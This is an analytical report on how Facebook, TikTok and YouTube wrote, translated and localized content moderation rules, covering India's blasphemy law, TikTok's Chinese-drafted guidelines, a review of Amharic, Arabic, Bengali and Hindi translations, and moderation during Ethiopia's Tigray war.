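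The closest offence at the time was section 295A of the Indian Penal Code. Four months before the leak, India's chief justice had explained its limits in an order of the Supreme Court. Misra (2018), in *Priya Prakash Varrier and Others Versus State of Telangana and Another*, dealt with a complaint that an actress had insulted Islam by winking during a film song based on a traditional Muslim one. To convict someone under section 295A, a court must find that the person

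- insulted, or tried to insult, the religion or religious beliefs of a class of Indian citizens, in words, images or some other form, and
- did so with the "deliberate and malicious intention of outraging the religious feelings" of that class.

Misra relied on an earlier judgment, which held that insults offered "unwittingly or carelessly" are not an offence. The section covers only an aggravated kind of insult, which the court thought likely to disturb public order. The judges threw out the case about the wink and barred further complaints over the song.

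Facebook's slide kept the insult but left out the intention, probably because a moderator with one post and a few seconds can see that it degrades a religion but not whether it is malicious. Courts establish intention from evidence, such as what the speaker said before and to whom. A rule for moderators has to describe something visible on a screen, and the simplest way to write one is to drop whatever isn't visible. Leaving out intention turned a narrow offence into a ban on a whole kind of speech.

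The slide and the section that Misra quoted were both in English, so the mistake did not come from translating between languages. A careful Hindi translation of the slide would have reproduced it, and checking the Hindi against the English would not have revealed it. Only someone who compared the slide with the statute could have caught it.

More documents, leaked to The Indian Express in January 2019, suggest that the slide may not have been a simple misreading. Facebook had a category called "locally illegal" content, with 20 markers for India. The Quint's *How Facebook Moderates India-Specific ‘Locally Illegal’ Content* gives the company's internal definition, which covered "Content that doesn't violate Facebook policy" and mentioned both respecting local law "when the government actively pursues enforcement" and the risk that a country might block Facebook. By this standard, Facebook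 could treat a post as "locally illegal" because it might anger the government, even if no court would convict the author.

The guidance on religion included the phrase "Humour is not allowed". Facebook's lawyers were also "more risk-averse" about religious images. If a user posted an offensive image with a caption that clearly condemned it, Facebook might still hide the post from people whose internet connection was in India. The guidance omitted section 295A's condition that the user must maliciously intend to outrage believers, and it also allowed Facebook to block a post when the caption showed that the user had no such intention.

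A lawyer who understood section 295A perfectly might have given the same advice to reduce business risk, since a government can block a website long before any court rules on a post. But Facebook presented the advice to moderators as a statement of Indian law. Anyone who later translated or revised the guidance and took the rule for law would assume they had to keep it, and wouldn't know it was a precaution they could relax once the danger passed.

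The instruction to "look out for" the phrase "Free Kashmir" was a similar precaution. Activists commonly use the slogan, which is legal in India. Facebook warned moderators that ignoring posts with the phrase could get the site blocked there. The documents in The Indian Express also listed "Azad Kashmir", "Kashmir belongs to Pakistan", maps, and pictures of protesters.

"Azad Kashmir" is the ordinary name of the part of Kashmir that Pakistan administers, but it looks like a translation of the slogan because "azad" is Urdu for "free". A moderator who looked out for the phrase would find posts by separatists, but also posts by Pakistani officials and local newspaper reports of things like bus accidents. Facebook's search for "kalar" similarly picked up the words for chairs and split peas.

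Facebook asked moderators to flag these posts, but flagging a post did not by itself remove it. The Wire reports that Facebook said it blocked "locally illegal" content only after receiving a government request and finding it valid. Bickert told ProPublica in 2017 that Facebook checked whether such a request came from the right authority and whether the post broke the law, and then sometimes hid the post only in that country. If Facebook followed this procedure every time, the bad slide wasted reviewers' time but few posts disappeared. But if the company acted only on official requests, it is hard to see why moderators should search for such posts.

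Scroll.in's *Facebook asks moderators in India to track posts about Kashmir, deities, tricolour* repeats the Express's finding that the markers contradicted Facebook's public policy, under which criticism of a religion was not hate speech, even in India. The two conflict less than this suggests, because Facebook defined "locally illegal" posts as ones that its own policy allowed. A post could therefore comply with the hate speech rule and still become unavailable in India. Indian users could not learn from the public rules that moderators were looking for such posts. Facebook did not answer the newspaper's questions about the guidelines or about how many other countries had similar ones.

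India replaced its penal code on 1 July 2024, and section 295A became section 299, according to IPC2BNS Converter's *IPC 295A → BNS 299*. The new text, in lawx.in's *Section 299 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* (2023), adds a mention of electronic communication and still requires deliberate and malicious intention. A slide that stated the old law correctly would have needed little more than a new section number.

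### TikTok's rules in Chinese and English

In March 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* made two of TikTok's internal documents public. One set out penalties for 64 livestream violations in 13 categories. The other described videos that moderators should keep out of the "For You" feed, where TikTok recommends videos to a wide audience. The Intercept concluded that ByteDance had drafted both in Chinese. One file was in clumsy English and referred to a Chinese font, and the other had long passages in both languages. Sources at TikTok said that staff in Beijing made the decisions, which the company's 12 offices around the world then received in rough English.

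A better translation would fix some of the rules, but others would confuse a moderator in Berlin or São Paulo however they were worded. The second column of this table gives each rule's likely meaning in ordinary English.

| TikTok's wording | Likely meaning | What a better translation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Give the finger on purpose over twice" | deliberately making the gesture repeatedly | nothing, once the number is clear |
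| "voice vulgarity" | vulgar or sexual speech and music | why a discussion of reproduction counts |
| "uglification or distortion" of a country's history | smearing or misrepresenting it | whose account of the history is correct |
| "disrupting national unity" | threatening the unity of the state, or harmony between ethnic groups | which statements do so |
| "inciting subversion of state power" | the same | where criticism of a government ends and subversion begins |

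The rule about the finger is usable despite its poor English, but it may contain a translation error. "Over twice" looks like a translation of *liang ci yishang*, which means "two times or more" in Chinese legal drafting because *yishang* includes the number itself. If that was the original, ByteDance meant to punish the second gesture, while a moderator who read the English would wait for the third. The penalty was a terminated stream and a one-day ban, so the error would have mattered little here, but it would matter more in a rule about repeated threats.

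TikTok's heading "voice vulgarity" is strange mainly because of its wording. If it were called something like "sexual audio", its ban on singing or playing pornographic music would make sense at once. But TikTok also put "discussing the topic of sexual reproduction" under this heading. Even if the rule were written in flawless English, a biology teacher's livestream would break it, because ByteDance had chosen to include the topic.

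"Uglification" is probably a literal translation of *chouhua*, an ordinary Chinese verb for smearing someone or presenting them in a bad light. Translating it as "vilifying" would have made the rule sound normal but no easier to apply. To decide whether a livestream distorts a country's history, a moderator needs an approved version of that history. The Communist Party supplies one in China, but a moderator in Germany has only the rule's examples. ByteDance gave three from the real world, including the "Tiananmen Square incidents". The rule covered every country's history and carried a permanent ban, but a moderator with only that guidance would have known best how to apply it to China's.

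"Disrupting national unity" also led to a permanent ban, and ByteDance left it undefined. Chinese officials use two different phrases that translators often render as "national unity": *guojia tongyi*, which refers to keeping the state's territory together, and *minzu tuanjie*, which refers to good relations between ethnic groups. Talk of independence for Taiwan goes against the first, while a racist joke goes against the second. A moderator who saw only the English could not have known which one ByteDance meant, so the translation probably did lose something here.

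Tubefilter's *TikTok Moderation Guidelines Show Users Were Punished For Political Content* (2020) contains the phrase "inciting subversion of state power". The translation is correct, as this is the standard English name of an offence in China's criminal law. The ban on harming "national honor and interests" follows a formula in the country's internet regulations of 2000. Chinese moderators would recognise these phrases and know roughly what the authorities expect, but TikTok never explained the legal culture behind them to moderators elsewhere.

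TikTok seems to have tried to adapt at least one rule to the United States. Tubefilter reports that streamers risked a permanent ban for exaggerating "the ethnic conflict between black and white". This looks like the Chinese concern with ethnic harmony applied to American race relations. The rule still treats public talk of ethnic conflict as a danger in itself, so an American livestream about racism in the police could have fallen under it. A streamer who degraded people because of their colour or disability faced only a month's suspension.

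The document on the "For You" feed also has odd English, including "slummy charactor" and "not worthing", but its meaning is clear. Moderators were to hold back videos of people with an "abnormal body shape", "too many wrinkles" or an "obvious beer belly", and videos from homes with a crack in the wall. ByteDance's stated reason was that such videos could lower the share of new users who stayed. TikTok's spokesman, Josh Gartner, called the policy "an early blunt attempt at preventing bullying", although the document did not mention bullying. The company made this rule because it wanted to grow and thought that poor and ugly people would put newcomers off, not because of Chinese law or translation.

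### TikTok's rules for particular countries

TikTok also had rules for individual countries, and some of them misjudged the country they covered. In September 2019 The Guardian described strict guidelines for countries with "conservative moral codes", including Turkey. Moderators there restricted content about alcohol, Kurdish separatism and homosexuality, including same-sex couples holding hands. But alcohol is legal in Turkey, and homosexuality has not been a crime there since the mid-19th century, as Soylu points out in *'They delete everything'*. The magazine Out reports that the rules also banned criticism of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, and of President Erdoğan.

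One Turkish rule covered "non-Islamic gods" and listed "Jesus, Maria, angels" as examples. Muslims revere Jesus as a prophet and honour his mother, and belief in angels is basic to their faith. Whoever wrote the rule apparently assumed that anything Christian must offend Muslims. A Turkish translator would have noticed the mistake immediately, but a translator's job is usually to translate the rule accurately, not to question it.

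In Facebook's slide on India and TikTok's rules for Turkey, people at each company described local restrictions as stricter than they were, perhaps because removing too much content seemed safer than angering a government. Localization made the rules worse for users in these cases, because it added bans that neither the company's global policy nor local law required.

TikTok's rules in Germany fitted into a table a few pages long. *Cheerfulness and censorship*, an article by Reuter and Köver for the news site netzpolitik.org, describes how moderators in Berlin, Barcelona and Beijing applied them. According to a source at the company, each moderator handled about 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift, or just under 30 seconds per item. German-speaking Chinese staff in Beijing took over at night.

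Moderators could delete a video, make it visible only to its author, keep it out of the recommended feed, or add a "Risk" tag that limited it in certain countries. TikTok had once used a tag called "Islam Offence" to hide videos in some regions, including a video of two men kissing. Reuter and Köver write that TikTok renamed the tag "Risk 3.4" after The Guardian's report and that its effect stayed the same. The new name is easier to defend but makes the tag's purpose less clear to moderators.

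*Auszug aus den Moderationskriterien von TikTok* (Netzpolitik.org, 2019) reproduces some of TikTok's rules as they stood before and after a revision in 2019. The old entry on "controversial events" covered protests, riots and marches in general. A note marked "RU", apparently for Russia, listed examples including independence for Northern Ireland, Quebec, Taiwan and Tibet, the Holocaust, the 1998 riots in Indonesia and the Tiananmen Square massacre. Apart from mentions of Putin and the 2014 revolution in Ukraine, the list had little to do with Russia. It reads like a list of topics that various governments might find awkward.

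In the revised version, TikTok removed that list and allowed footage of peaceful assemblies. It still kept videos of violent conflicts out of the feed and left "specific enforcement" to the local trust and safety team. People who know the country are less likely to make errors such as mistaking a prophet for a foreign god. But the new text contained less that anyone could check, and two local teams could interpret "conflicts" very differently without either breaking the rule.

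Another TikTok rule limited the reach of disabled people. Moderators tagged videos of users they thought vulnerable to bullying so that the videos could be seen only in the country of upload. The rule's examples were "facial disfigurement", "autism" and "Down syndrome", according to *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*. TikTok also removed some users' videos from the recommended feed once they passed a certain number of views. Moderators had to recognise autism from a clip of perhaps 15 seconds. They understood the rule but could not change it. Staff objected repeatedly, a source told netzpolitik.org, and managers in China dismissed the complaints.

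### Evidence from leaked documents

TikTok answered each of these reports by saying that the rules were old. It told The Guardian that it had retired the guidelines in May 2019. The Daily Dot reported that a spokesperson said the Turkish rules about gay and transgender people were "no longer in use" and that the company had made progress towards "a more robust localised approach". Other evidence casts doubt on some of the dates.

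| Rules | TikTok's account | Evidence of later use |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on political content | changed in May 2019, or "much earlier" in a later statement | a source told Reuter and Köver that the change followed The Guardian's report in September 2019 |
| Limits on disabled users | chosen "at the beginning" and never meant to last | documents show them in force until at least September 2019 |
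| Livestream penalties | mostly out of use, and some perhaps never in place | sources told The Intercept that they applied until at least late 2019 |
| Limits on "ugly" and poor users | out of use before The Intercept obtained them | sources told The Intercept that they applied until at least late 2019 |

The evidence is strongest for the rules on disabled users because it comes from documents. The other entries depend on anonymous sources, though netzpolitik.org checked its source's identity and employment contract.

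A leaked document can prove that someone at a company wrote an instruction, but it is much weaker evidence of what moderators did with it. Nese Idil, who supervised Turkish moderators in TikTok's Istanbul office until May 2019, told Soylu that "the guidelines don't matter" and that superiors deleted whatever they disliked. She said that at first they did not want videos of people with dogs, which they considered un-Islamic, and that one manager wanted videos from villages and shantytowns removed. Idil had been fired and was in a legal dispute over her treatment, so her account calls for some caution. But what she said about villages resembles the written rule about "slums, rural fields" that The Intercept later published. If she is right, even a perfect copy of the Turkish rules would be a poor guide to moderation in Turkey.

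A known rule that seems to explain a removal may not be the reason for it. In 2016, Facebook deleted posts by Kashmiri activists and blocked the accounts of one group's members on the same day. The instruction to look out for "Free Kashmir" could explain this. But moderators may instead have applied a rule, reported by ProPublica, that Facebook then had against praising violence "to resist occupation of an internationally recognized state", or they may have made mistakes. Nobody outside the company can tell without a record of the reason for each removal.

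Leaks go out of date quickly, too. Facebook changed one of its hate speech presentations more than 20 times in five months, according to Motherboard. Some of the changes were large enough to require new training for moderators. A reporter who obtained the slides one month could fairly accuse Facebook of an error that it had corrected by the next. Some moderators might still be using the old version, though, as the Ma Ba Tha deck shows.

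Journalists often retype leaked documents to protect their sources, which also makes it harder to study how the rules were translated. Netzpolitik.org released a copy of TikTok's rules, The Intercept recreated its two documents, and ProPublica redrew Facebook's slides. The netzpolitik.org copy contains misspellings such as "Decpiction" and "Initimate", but these could be TikTok's or the typist's, so they are not evidence of bad translation at TikTok. The Chinese font in The Intercept's file and the passages in two languages are better evidence, because a typist is unlikely to have added them by accident.

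## Facebook's and YouTube's rules in Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi

Facebook and YouTube publish their rules in dozens of languages, so anyone can check the translations. Hardly anyone had done so before 2022. In November of that year, Internews and Localization Lab, a group whose volunteers translate technology for speakers of minority languages, published a review of the Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi translations. The review describes an Arabic rule that restricted telephone calls instead of calls to violence, and an Amharic hate speech rule that itself contained a slur.

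### How the review worked

The reviewers read 162 translated policies: all 24 of Facebook's Community Standards in Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi, and all 22 of YouTube's Community Guidelines in Arabic, Bengali and Hindi. YouTube had withdrawn its Amharic translation shortly before the review began. The organisers chose Amharic and Bengali because they had heard that the translations were very poor, and Arabic and Hindi because so many people use the platforms in those languages. The four languages are therefore not a fair sample of all those in which the companies publish rules.

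Two translators per language assessed each policy in eight categories, including accuracy, clarity, consistency, reading level and fit with the local context. They rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that the translation conveyed the English meaning without omitting or changing anything. They also wrote comments with examples. Internews published many of the examples but none of the scores, so readers can't see how often the two translators for a language disagreed.

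| Language | Facebook's rules | YouTube's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | unusable for most speakers | withdrawn before the review |
| Arabic | readable, with errors in key terms | coherent, but close to English phrasing |
| Bengali | limited quality, with Indian and Hindu usage | limited quality, with words and sentences missing |
| Hindi | limited quality, with many English words | readable, with many English words |

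Atnafu Brhane, who reviewed the Amharic text, had not known it existed and needed the English version to understand it, according to session captions published by the Internet Governance Forum (2022). Most Amharic speakers who open the page cannot rely on the English version for help.

### Mistranslated words

Facebook's English policy on violence contained the sentence "We may also restrict calls to bring armaments to certain locations". In the Arabic version, "calls" became *almukalamat*, which means telephone calls. Someone who read only the Arabic would conclude that Facebook listened to phone conversations and might block those about taking weapons somewhere. Internews points out that this contradicts Facebook's statements that calls can be encrypted. A reader might also conclude that written appeals to bring weapons were allowed, though that seems less likely because few people would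 expect a social network to restrict only phone calls.

Another error in the same Arabic policy did more to change what the policy covered. Facebook forbade users to admit to "mid-severity violence", with exceptions for self-defence, combat sports and "a context of redemption", which presumably meant people describing a violent past that they regret. The Arabic word is closer to "salvation", so a reader could conclude that Facebook allows people to boast of violence committed for a religious cause. This mistake was easy to make because "redemption" also has a religious sense in English. Facebook also hadn't explained what "mid-severity" meant, so even a perfect translation would have left readers of both languages guessing.

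Facebook's Amharic policy on nudity translated "squeezing female breasts" as "crushing" them. A reader would think the rule was about injuring women rather than sexual images, and would be confused by its exception for breastfeeding.

Many of the other errors come from translating one word at a time:

| Version | English text | What the translation says | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
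| Amharic, Facebook | Community Standards | levels of society | the page is about social classes |
| Amharic, Facebook | access, as in "unauthorized access" | arrival or destination, in some places | the rule is about entering a place |
| Bengali, Facebook | immediate family members | quick or prompt family members | relatives must act fast |
| Bengali, Facebook | victims of murder and suicide | people afflicted or infected | the rule is about disease |
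| Hindi, Facebook | "cover" disturbing content | put a lid on it | something happens to the picture, but it isn't clear what |
| Arabic, YouTube | cigarette bombs | fumigation cigarettes | YouTube bans a pest-control product |

YouTube's Bengali text was incomplete. The impersonation policy was missing its numbers, and some sentences lacked words such as "report", "creator" and "sign-in credentials". Some policy names and whole sentences were still in English. Readers may not notice the missing words, though they can see that the English sentences need translating.

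Lawfare found something similar when it tested the labels that platforms attach to misleading posts. When a label had no translation, YouTube hid it, while other platforms showed it in English. People who used YouTube in Bengali, Portuguese or Russian therefore saw no warning about vaccine misinformation.

### Legal and religious terms in Arabic

Where Facebook's English rules referred to what is legal or lawful, the Arabic version regularly used *shar'i*, a word associated with Islamic religious law. Internews recommends *qanuni*, which refers to state law, or *mashru'*, "lawful". A reader who took *shar'i* in its religious sense would conclude that Facebook applied religious law. This matters for anything that a state permits but Islamic law forbids, such as alcohol in many Arab countries.

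The confusion is probably milder than this suggests. Arabic newspapers routinely use *shar'i* in the phrase for illegal immigration, and their readers don't suppose that the migrants have broken a religious rule. *Mashru'* even comes from the same root. But newspaper readers know which law the reporter means. The ambiguous adjective makes it harder for readers of Facebook's rules to work out whether an American company means United States law, the law of their own country or something else.

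The translation of "blasphemy" is a clearer mistake. The translator used a term specific to Islam, although Arabic has another, *tajdif*, that applies to any religion. A Christian in Egypt or Lebanon who read the rule would conclude that it covered only offences against Islam.

### A slur in the Amharic hate speech rule

Facebook's hate speech policy protects "refugees, migrants, immigrants, and asylum seekers" from the most severe attacks. The Amharic version translated "migrants" as *met'e*, a highly insulting word closer in meaning to "foreigner." Internews reports that Ethiopian politicians used the word during the country's civil conflict when urging people to take up arms to protect their land. The reviewers preferred *filisetenyoche*, a respectful word for people who have migrated.

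Suppose an Ethiopian user sees a post that calls a neighbouring family *met'e* and checks Facebook's rule before reporting it. The rule uses the same word as the normal name for people Facebook says it protects, so the user could reasonably conclude that the word is acceptable. The translator might not have found the problem in a bilingual dictionary, because *met'e* does refer to people who have come from elsewhere. The translator needed to know who was using the word in 2022, and against whom.

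Facebook first translated its rules into Amharic after riots in 2020 that followed the murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council says Facebook also translated them into Oromo, but Internews found no Oromo version two years later. Facebook may have withdrawn it, as YouTube did with its Amharic text, or may never have finished it.

### One Bengali text for India and Bangladesh

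Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim, and of the Indian state of West Bengal, where most are Hindu. Speakers on either side of the border understand each other but use different words for some ordinary things, including water. Facebook's translation followed the standard Bengali of West Bengal and often used words that Hindus prefer.

Facebook's policy on violence singles out "places of worship" for protection, which the translator rendered as *upasana sthal*. The reviewers understood this as a Hindu place of worship. Muslims, who worship in a *masjid*, or mosque, could conclude that the rule protected temples and not mosques. Changing the phrase to *masjid* would exclude temples instead. A list of temples, mosques and churches would be longer than the English but would cover the same places.

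Facebook also used the Hindu term for religious sacrifice, which users may not depict, according to Internews. Hindus and Muslims have separate words for it and don't use them interchangeably. A Muslim reader could reasonably think the rule didn't cover pictures of the animals slaughtered at Eid al-Adha, and a Hindu reader could reasonably conclude that Facebook had singled out Hindu ritual. As far as the English text shows, Facebook intended neither meaning.

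YouTube's problems of this kind were less serious. Its Bengali word for "official", *adhikarik*, is familiar in West Bengal but not in Bangladesh, where it would probably only puzzle readers.

The reviewers' complaints about Hindi concern class more than region. Both companies wrote English words such as "third party", "scam" and "Ponzi" in Hindi letters. Someone who knows no English can pronounce these words but still not know what the rule forbids. Yet the reviewers also said YouTube's mix of Hindi and English sounded natural and conversational, and they criticised Facebook's Hindi for terms that nobody uses. A translator can't resolve both complaints by always choosing the Hindi word or always keeping the English one. Internews recommends a short glossary, which would let the text keep "scam" and explain it.

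### American examples

Dragana Kaurin, Localization Lab's director, told the Internet Governance Forum that the review's title, *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?*, is a politer version of a question two of its translators wrote in their comments. McVeigh killed 168 people with a bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995. Facebook's ban on praising dangerous people included "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr" as an example of a forbidden statement, according to the change log in Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals*.

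A reader who has never heard of McVeigh might think the sentence is about a missionary or a murdered politician, and conclude that Facebook forbids calling anyone a martyr. The other examples in the list made this misreading less likely because they mentioned Hitler, Islamic State fighters and Brenton Tarrant, who murdered 51 Muslims in New Zealand in 2019. Most readers would recognise at least one of these names and guess what kind of person McVeigh was.

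The Bengali reviewers objected to the sentence about the Islamic State because it associated Muslims with terrorism. Their case would have been stronger if this had been the only example, but Meta's change log shows it alongside mentions of Hitler, McVeigh and Tarrant. Internews places the sentence in the policy on violence and incitement, while the change log shows it in the policy on dangerous organisations.

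YouTube's firearms policy banned the "No Lackin Challenge", an American stunt in which someone points a gun at an unsuspecting person to see whether that person is armed too. The stunt is almost unknown in Bangladesh and India. A Bengali reader would not know from the name what YouTube had banned or what similar stunts it might ban, and could conclude that the policy was meant for Americans.

Some examples made sense in Bengali but were misleading. Facebook described sharing pictures of women without a veil as harmful, probably to protect women whom such pictures could endanger. Bengali women don't have to wear veils, so a Bengali reader might conclude that ordinary family photographs broke the rules. The hate speech policy also listed "cows" as an example of abuse, though many Hindus venerate cows.

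Internews recommends replacing such examples with local ones. That works for McVeigh and the gun stunt, because any well-known terrorist or dangerous dare would illustrate the same rule. It doesn't work for "FTO" ("Foreign Terrorist Organization"), which Facebook left in Latin letters in the Arabic text, because replacing the United States government's list with an Egyptian or Saudi one would change which groups Facebook bans. Arabic readers need the abbreviation spelled out, and they need to know that the United States government draws up the list and that "foreign" means foreign to the United States.

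The recommendation has the same problem in Hindi. The reviewers noted that Facebook names Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism as hateful ideologies, and suggested that caste and Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism, would mean more to Indian readers. Caste is easy to add because Meta's *Hateful Conduct* already lists it as a protected characteristic, so an insult against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, would illustrate an existing rule. But Meta has designated the four ideologies and bans support for them. If a translator added Hindutva to that list, the Hindi version would ban support for the ideology of India's governing party while the English version allowed it. The people who write the policy should decide whether to ban such support.

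### How strong the evidence is

Two translators per language can establish that *almukalamat* means telephone calls, but not how most users would understand a page. Internews names the lack of a representative sample of users as the review's main limitation. The translators also read every policy closely alongside the English, which hardly any user does. Even the moderator of the session at the Internet Governance Forum had not read the rules before the project.

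A survey can fill this gap. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath showed people posts in Mandarin and in automatic English translation and asked whether each broke Facebook's rules. The answers differed significantly between the versions. Researchers could instead vary the language of the rules, giving one group the Amharic version and another the English, and asking both to judge the same posts.

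A few of the review's examples are doubtful. Its Bengali section says that Facebook translated the privacy setting "public to friends-only" as "from friend to all", which would reverse the meaning. But Bengali puts the word for "from" after the noun, and the phrase that Internews prints seems to mean "from everyone to friend", which is clumsy but keeps the original direction. In the Hindi section, the reviewer criticises a sentence about killing terrorists for suggesting that Facebook bans only direct violence. The sentence closely matches "Terrorists deserve to be killed", which Meta's *Violence and incitement* gives as an example of a threat it does not consider credible. Either the Hindi text had lost that explanation, or the reviewer missed it.

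Internews inferred from the errors that the companies had used machine translation without enough human checking. The Amharic text confused singular and plural throughout and used English commas, and many phrases in all four languages followed the English word for word. Automatic translation typically makes these mistakes, but so can a hurried person who receives a policy in separate fragments. Some other errors suggest that people were involved and may have edited a machine's draft in places. YouTube's Bengali text misspelled "suicide" and Facebook's Arabic text misspelled "dangerous organizations", and translation programs seldom misspell common words.

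The question the translators answered was also slightly leading, because one of the statements they rated was that inconsistencies "may be the result of machine translation". Internews mostly writes that the translations "appeared" to rely on machines, but Kaurin left out this caution at the Internet Governance Forum and asked why such wealthy companies were using machine translation. Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied doing so.

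The review covers only the public rules. Meta's moderators work from guidance in English, so the Arabic mistake about telephone calls would not have led them to leave up calls to violence. That guidance could also use different examples from the public rules. An internal Facebook document illustrates praise with the sentence "Hizbul Mujahideen is looking out for Kashmiris like me", about an armed group that many Indian readers would know. Facebook had at least one good South Asian example for its moderators, while its public rules in Hindi used McVeigh as an example.

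Bad translations mainly harm users, who rely on the public rules to decide what to post, what to report and whether to appeal. They can also weaken enforcement, as Internews argues, though less than when Facebook relied on users to find most violations. User reports probably still matter most in languages such as Amharic, where companies have fewer examples for training classifiers.

### Changes since the review

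Neither Meta nor Google, which owns YouTube, appears to have replied publicly to the review. Internews had asked both to commit to a full check of their translations, publish rules in every language their products support, and test each translation on users. It also recommended translating each text back into English to look for errors. This would immediately reveal the "levels of society" error, but it could easily miss the mistaken use of *almukalamat* ("telephone calls"), because a translator might render the word simply as "calls".

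Meta has changed some of the English passages behind the review's examples. During 2026 they stood as follows:

| English passage | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr" | gone |
| KKK, American Nazi Party, FTO | still there |
| "calls to bring armaments" | replaced by a ban on threats "to bring weapons to a location" |
| "mid-severity violence" | explained as violence that could lead to serious injury |
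| "redemption" | still there |
| "refugees, migrants, immigrants, and asylum seekers" | still there |

Meta deleted the McVeigh sentence for reasons unrelated to translation. The sentence was an example in the old definition of praise, which Meta dropped. Meta's *DOI Policy Update 2024* (2024) explains that this definition was too broad. In August 2023, The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta had circulated a revised policy internally, including a change from "praise" to "glorification", but had not yet published the new wording.

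Meta's new examples about Hizbul Mujahideen and al-Shabab, an armed group in Somalia, should help readers in South Asia and East Africa. But Meta also added examples about the "Buffalo Supermarket" shooting and Salvador Ramos, whose name reviewers in Dhaka or Addis Ababa may not recognize. Ramos murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Texas in 2022.

It is unclear whether Meta has corrected *met'e*, *almukalamat* or the Arabic for "redemption". An old mistake may disappear when the English of a rule changes and someone translates the new sentence. The English sentence about migrants has not changed, so Meta would have had to correct the Amharic deliberately. Meta still treats its policy website as sufficient warning to users, telling them in its *Policies* that updates posted there "will serve as notice" of any change. In March 2026 it was still showing Marathi speakers its page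 on enforcement in English.

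## Ethiopia during the Tigray war

In November 2020 Ethiopia's federal government, under Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, went to war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray. The war lasted until a peace agreement in November 2022. An estimated 600,000 to 800,000 people died, according to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) page *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*. Ethiopia's four most spoken languages are Oromo, Amharic, Somali and Tigrinya. Amharic is the federal government's working language, and Tigrinya is the main language of Tigray. The Oversight Board reviewed two Facebook posts from the war, both in Amharic, although a Tigrayan government office wrote one of them.

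### Rules, reviewers and classifiers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed many internal documents and told the US Congress that the company was fuelling ethnic violence in Ethiopia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook’s Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* reports that the documents record repeated failures to moderate Ethiopian posts, and argues that Facebook knew of the problem but barely changed its approach in smaller countries.

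When the war began, Facebook's rules had been available in Amharic for a few months at most, and most Amharic speakers could not use the translation. People who sent comments to the Oversight Board in 2021 also complained that Meta had too few moderators who spoke Ethiopian languages.

Meta told the Board that it had launched its first classifiers for Amharic and Oromo in October 2020, one month before the war, and added others in June 2021 to detect hate speech, incitement and bullying. It also said it employed moderators for Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. Meta did not mention a classifier for Tigrinya, so moderation in that language probably depended more on users' reports.

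Meta also put Ethiopia in its highest risk category in late 2020. It set up temporary teams of experts to watch its platforms during the June 2021 elections and again that September, and closed each within the month. It opened a third on November 4, 2021, as Tigrayan forces advanced towards the capital.

Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies, including Meta, to keep in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society groups and give them a fast way to report dangerous posts (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

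### The Raya Kobo post

In late July 2021, a man who said he was from Raya, in the Amhara region, wrote on Facebook that the TPLF had killed and raped people in the town of Raya Kobo and looted their property. He said that Tigrayan civilians had helped and that his information came from residents. He ended the post with "we will ensure our freedom through our struggle". Nearly 5,000 people saw it.

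According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, Meta's Amharic classifier scored this post too low for automatic removal, but Meta also sent low-scoring posts to moderators to improve the classifier. A moderator on the Amharic team removed the post as hate speech, and a second upheld the removal on appeal. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided that both moderators had been wrong and restored the post, explaining that it did not target Tigrayans as an ethnic group. The Board then ordered Meta to remove it again under a different rule, which prohibits "unverifiable rumors" that add to the risk of imminent violence.

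Part of the disagreement may come from differences between English translations of the post. In the version by Meta's regional team, Tigrayan "teachers, health professionals and merchants" were leading TPLF forces to women and property. In the version by an outside translation company that Meta hired, the teachers, health workers and merchants were the residents who had supplied the information, and "the Tigreans, who know the area very well" were leading the fighters from door to door.

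The difference matters because Facebook's hate speech rule protected ethnic groups and most subsets of them, but not a subset "described as having carried out violent crimes or sexual offenses". A reader of the first version could apply that exception to the accused merchants and teachers, but it is much harder to apply to an accusation against "the Tigreans". Meta's explanation to the Board relied on the regional team's translation, which might be why the company saw no attack on an ethnic group. The Board did not make this connection, but it called Meta's explanation incorrect and lacking in detail, and said the prevailing meaning was that Tigrayan civilians had assisted in the atrocities.

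Meta's internal guidance defined an unverifiable rumour as a claim whose source is extremely hard or impossible to trace, or one too vague for anyone to disprove. Meta argued that it had no evidence the post met this definition, because no fact-checker had examined the post and none of Meta's local partners had sent it for further review. The Board pointed out that nobody could have checked the claims at the time, because communications in the Amhara region were cut off and journalists and international observers could not get in.

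The user told the Board that his post "is truth" and that he wanted to protect his community. The Board accepted that accurate reports of atrocities can save lives, but found nothing specific in the post that could warn anyone or document a crime. That finding may be a little harsh. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-014-FB-UA*, he had named six places. The Board gave more weight to the danger of accusing an ethnic group of complicity during an ethnic war. Commenters under the post had already called for revenge.

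The Board thought the term "unverifiable rumor" clear enough for a case like this one, but a man passing on what residents had told him might well not have thought of it as a rumour. The public rules did not define the term in English, so even a perfect Amharic translation would not have shown him whether it counted as one.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to commission an independent study of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech and rumours in Ethiopia since June 2020. It wanted the study to examine whether Meta's language capabilities were adequate, and it asked Meta to publish the study in full. Meta promised only to "assess the feasibility", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta to consider investigating whether Facebook was used to spread hate speech*. Meta later described the recommendation as work it already does but published nothing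 to demonstrate this, according to the Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024). Outsiders therefore still lack an assessment of how many reviewers Meta had in each language and how well they did.

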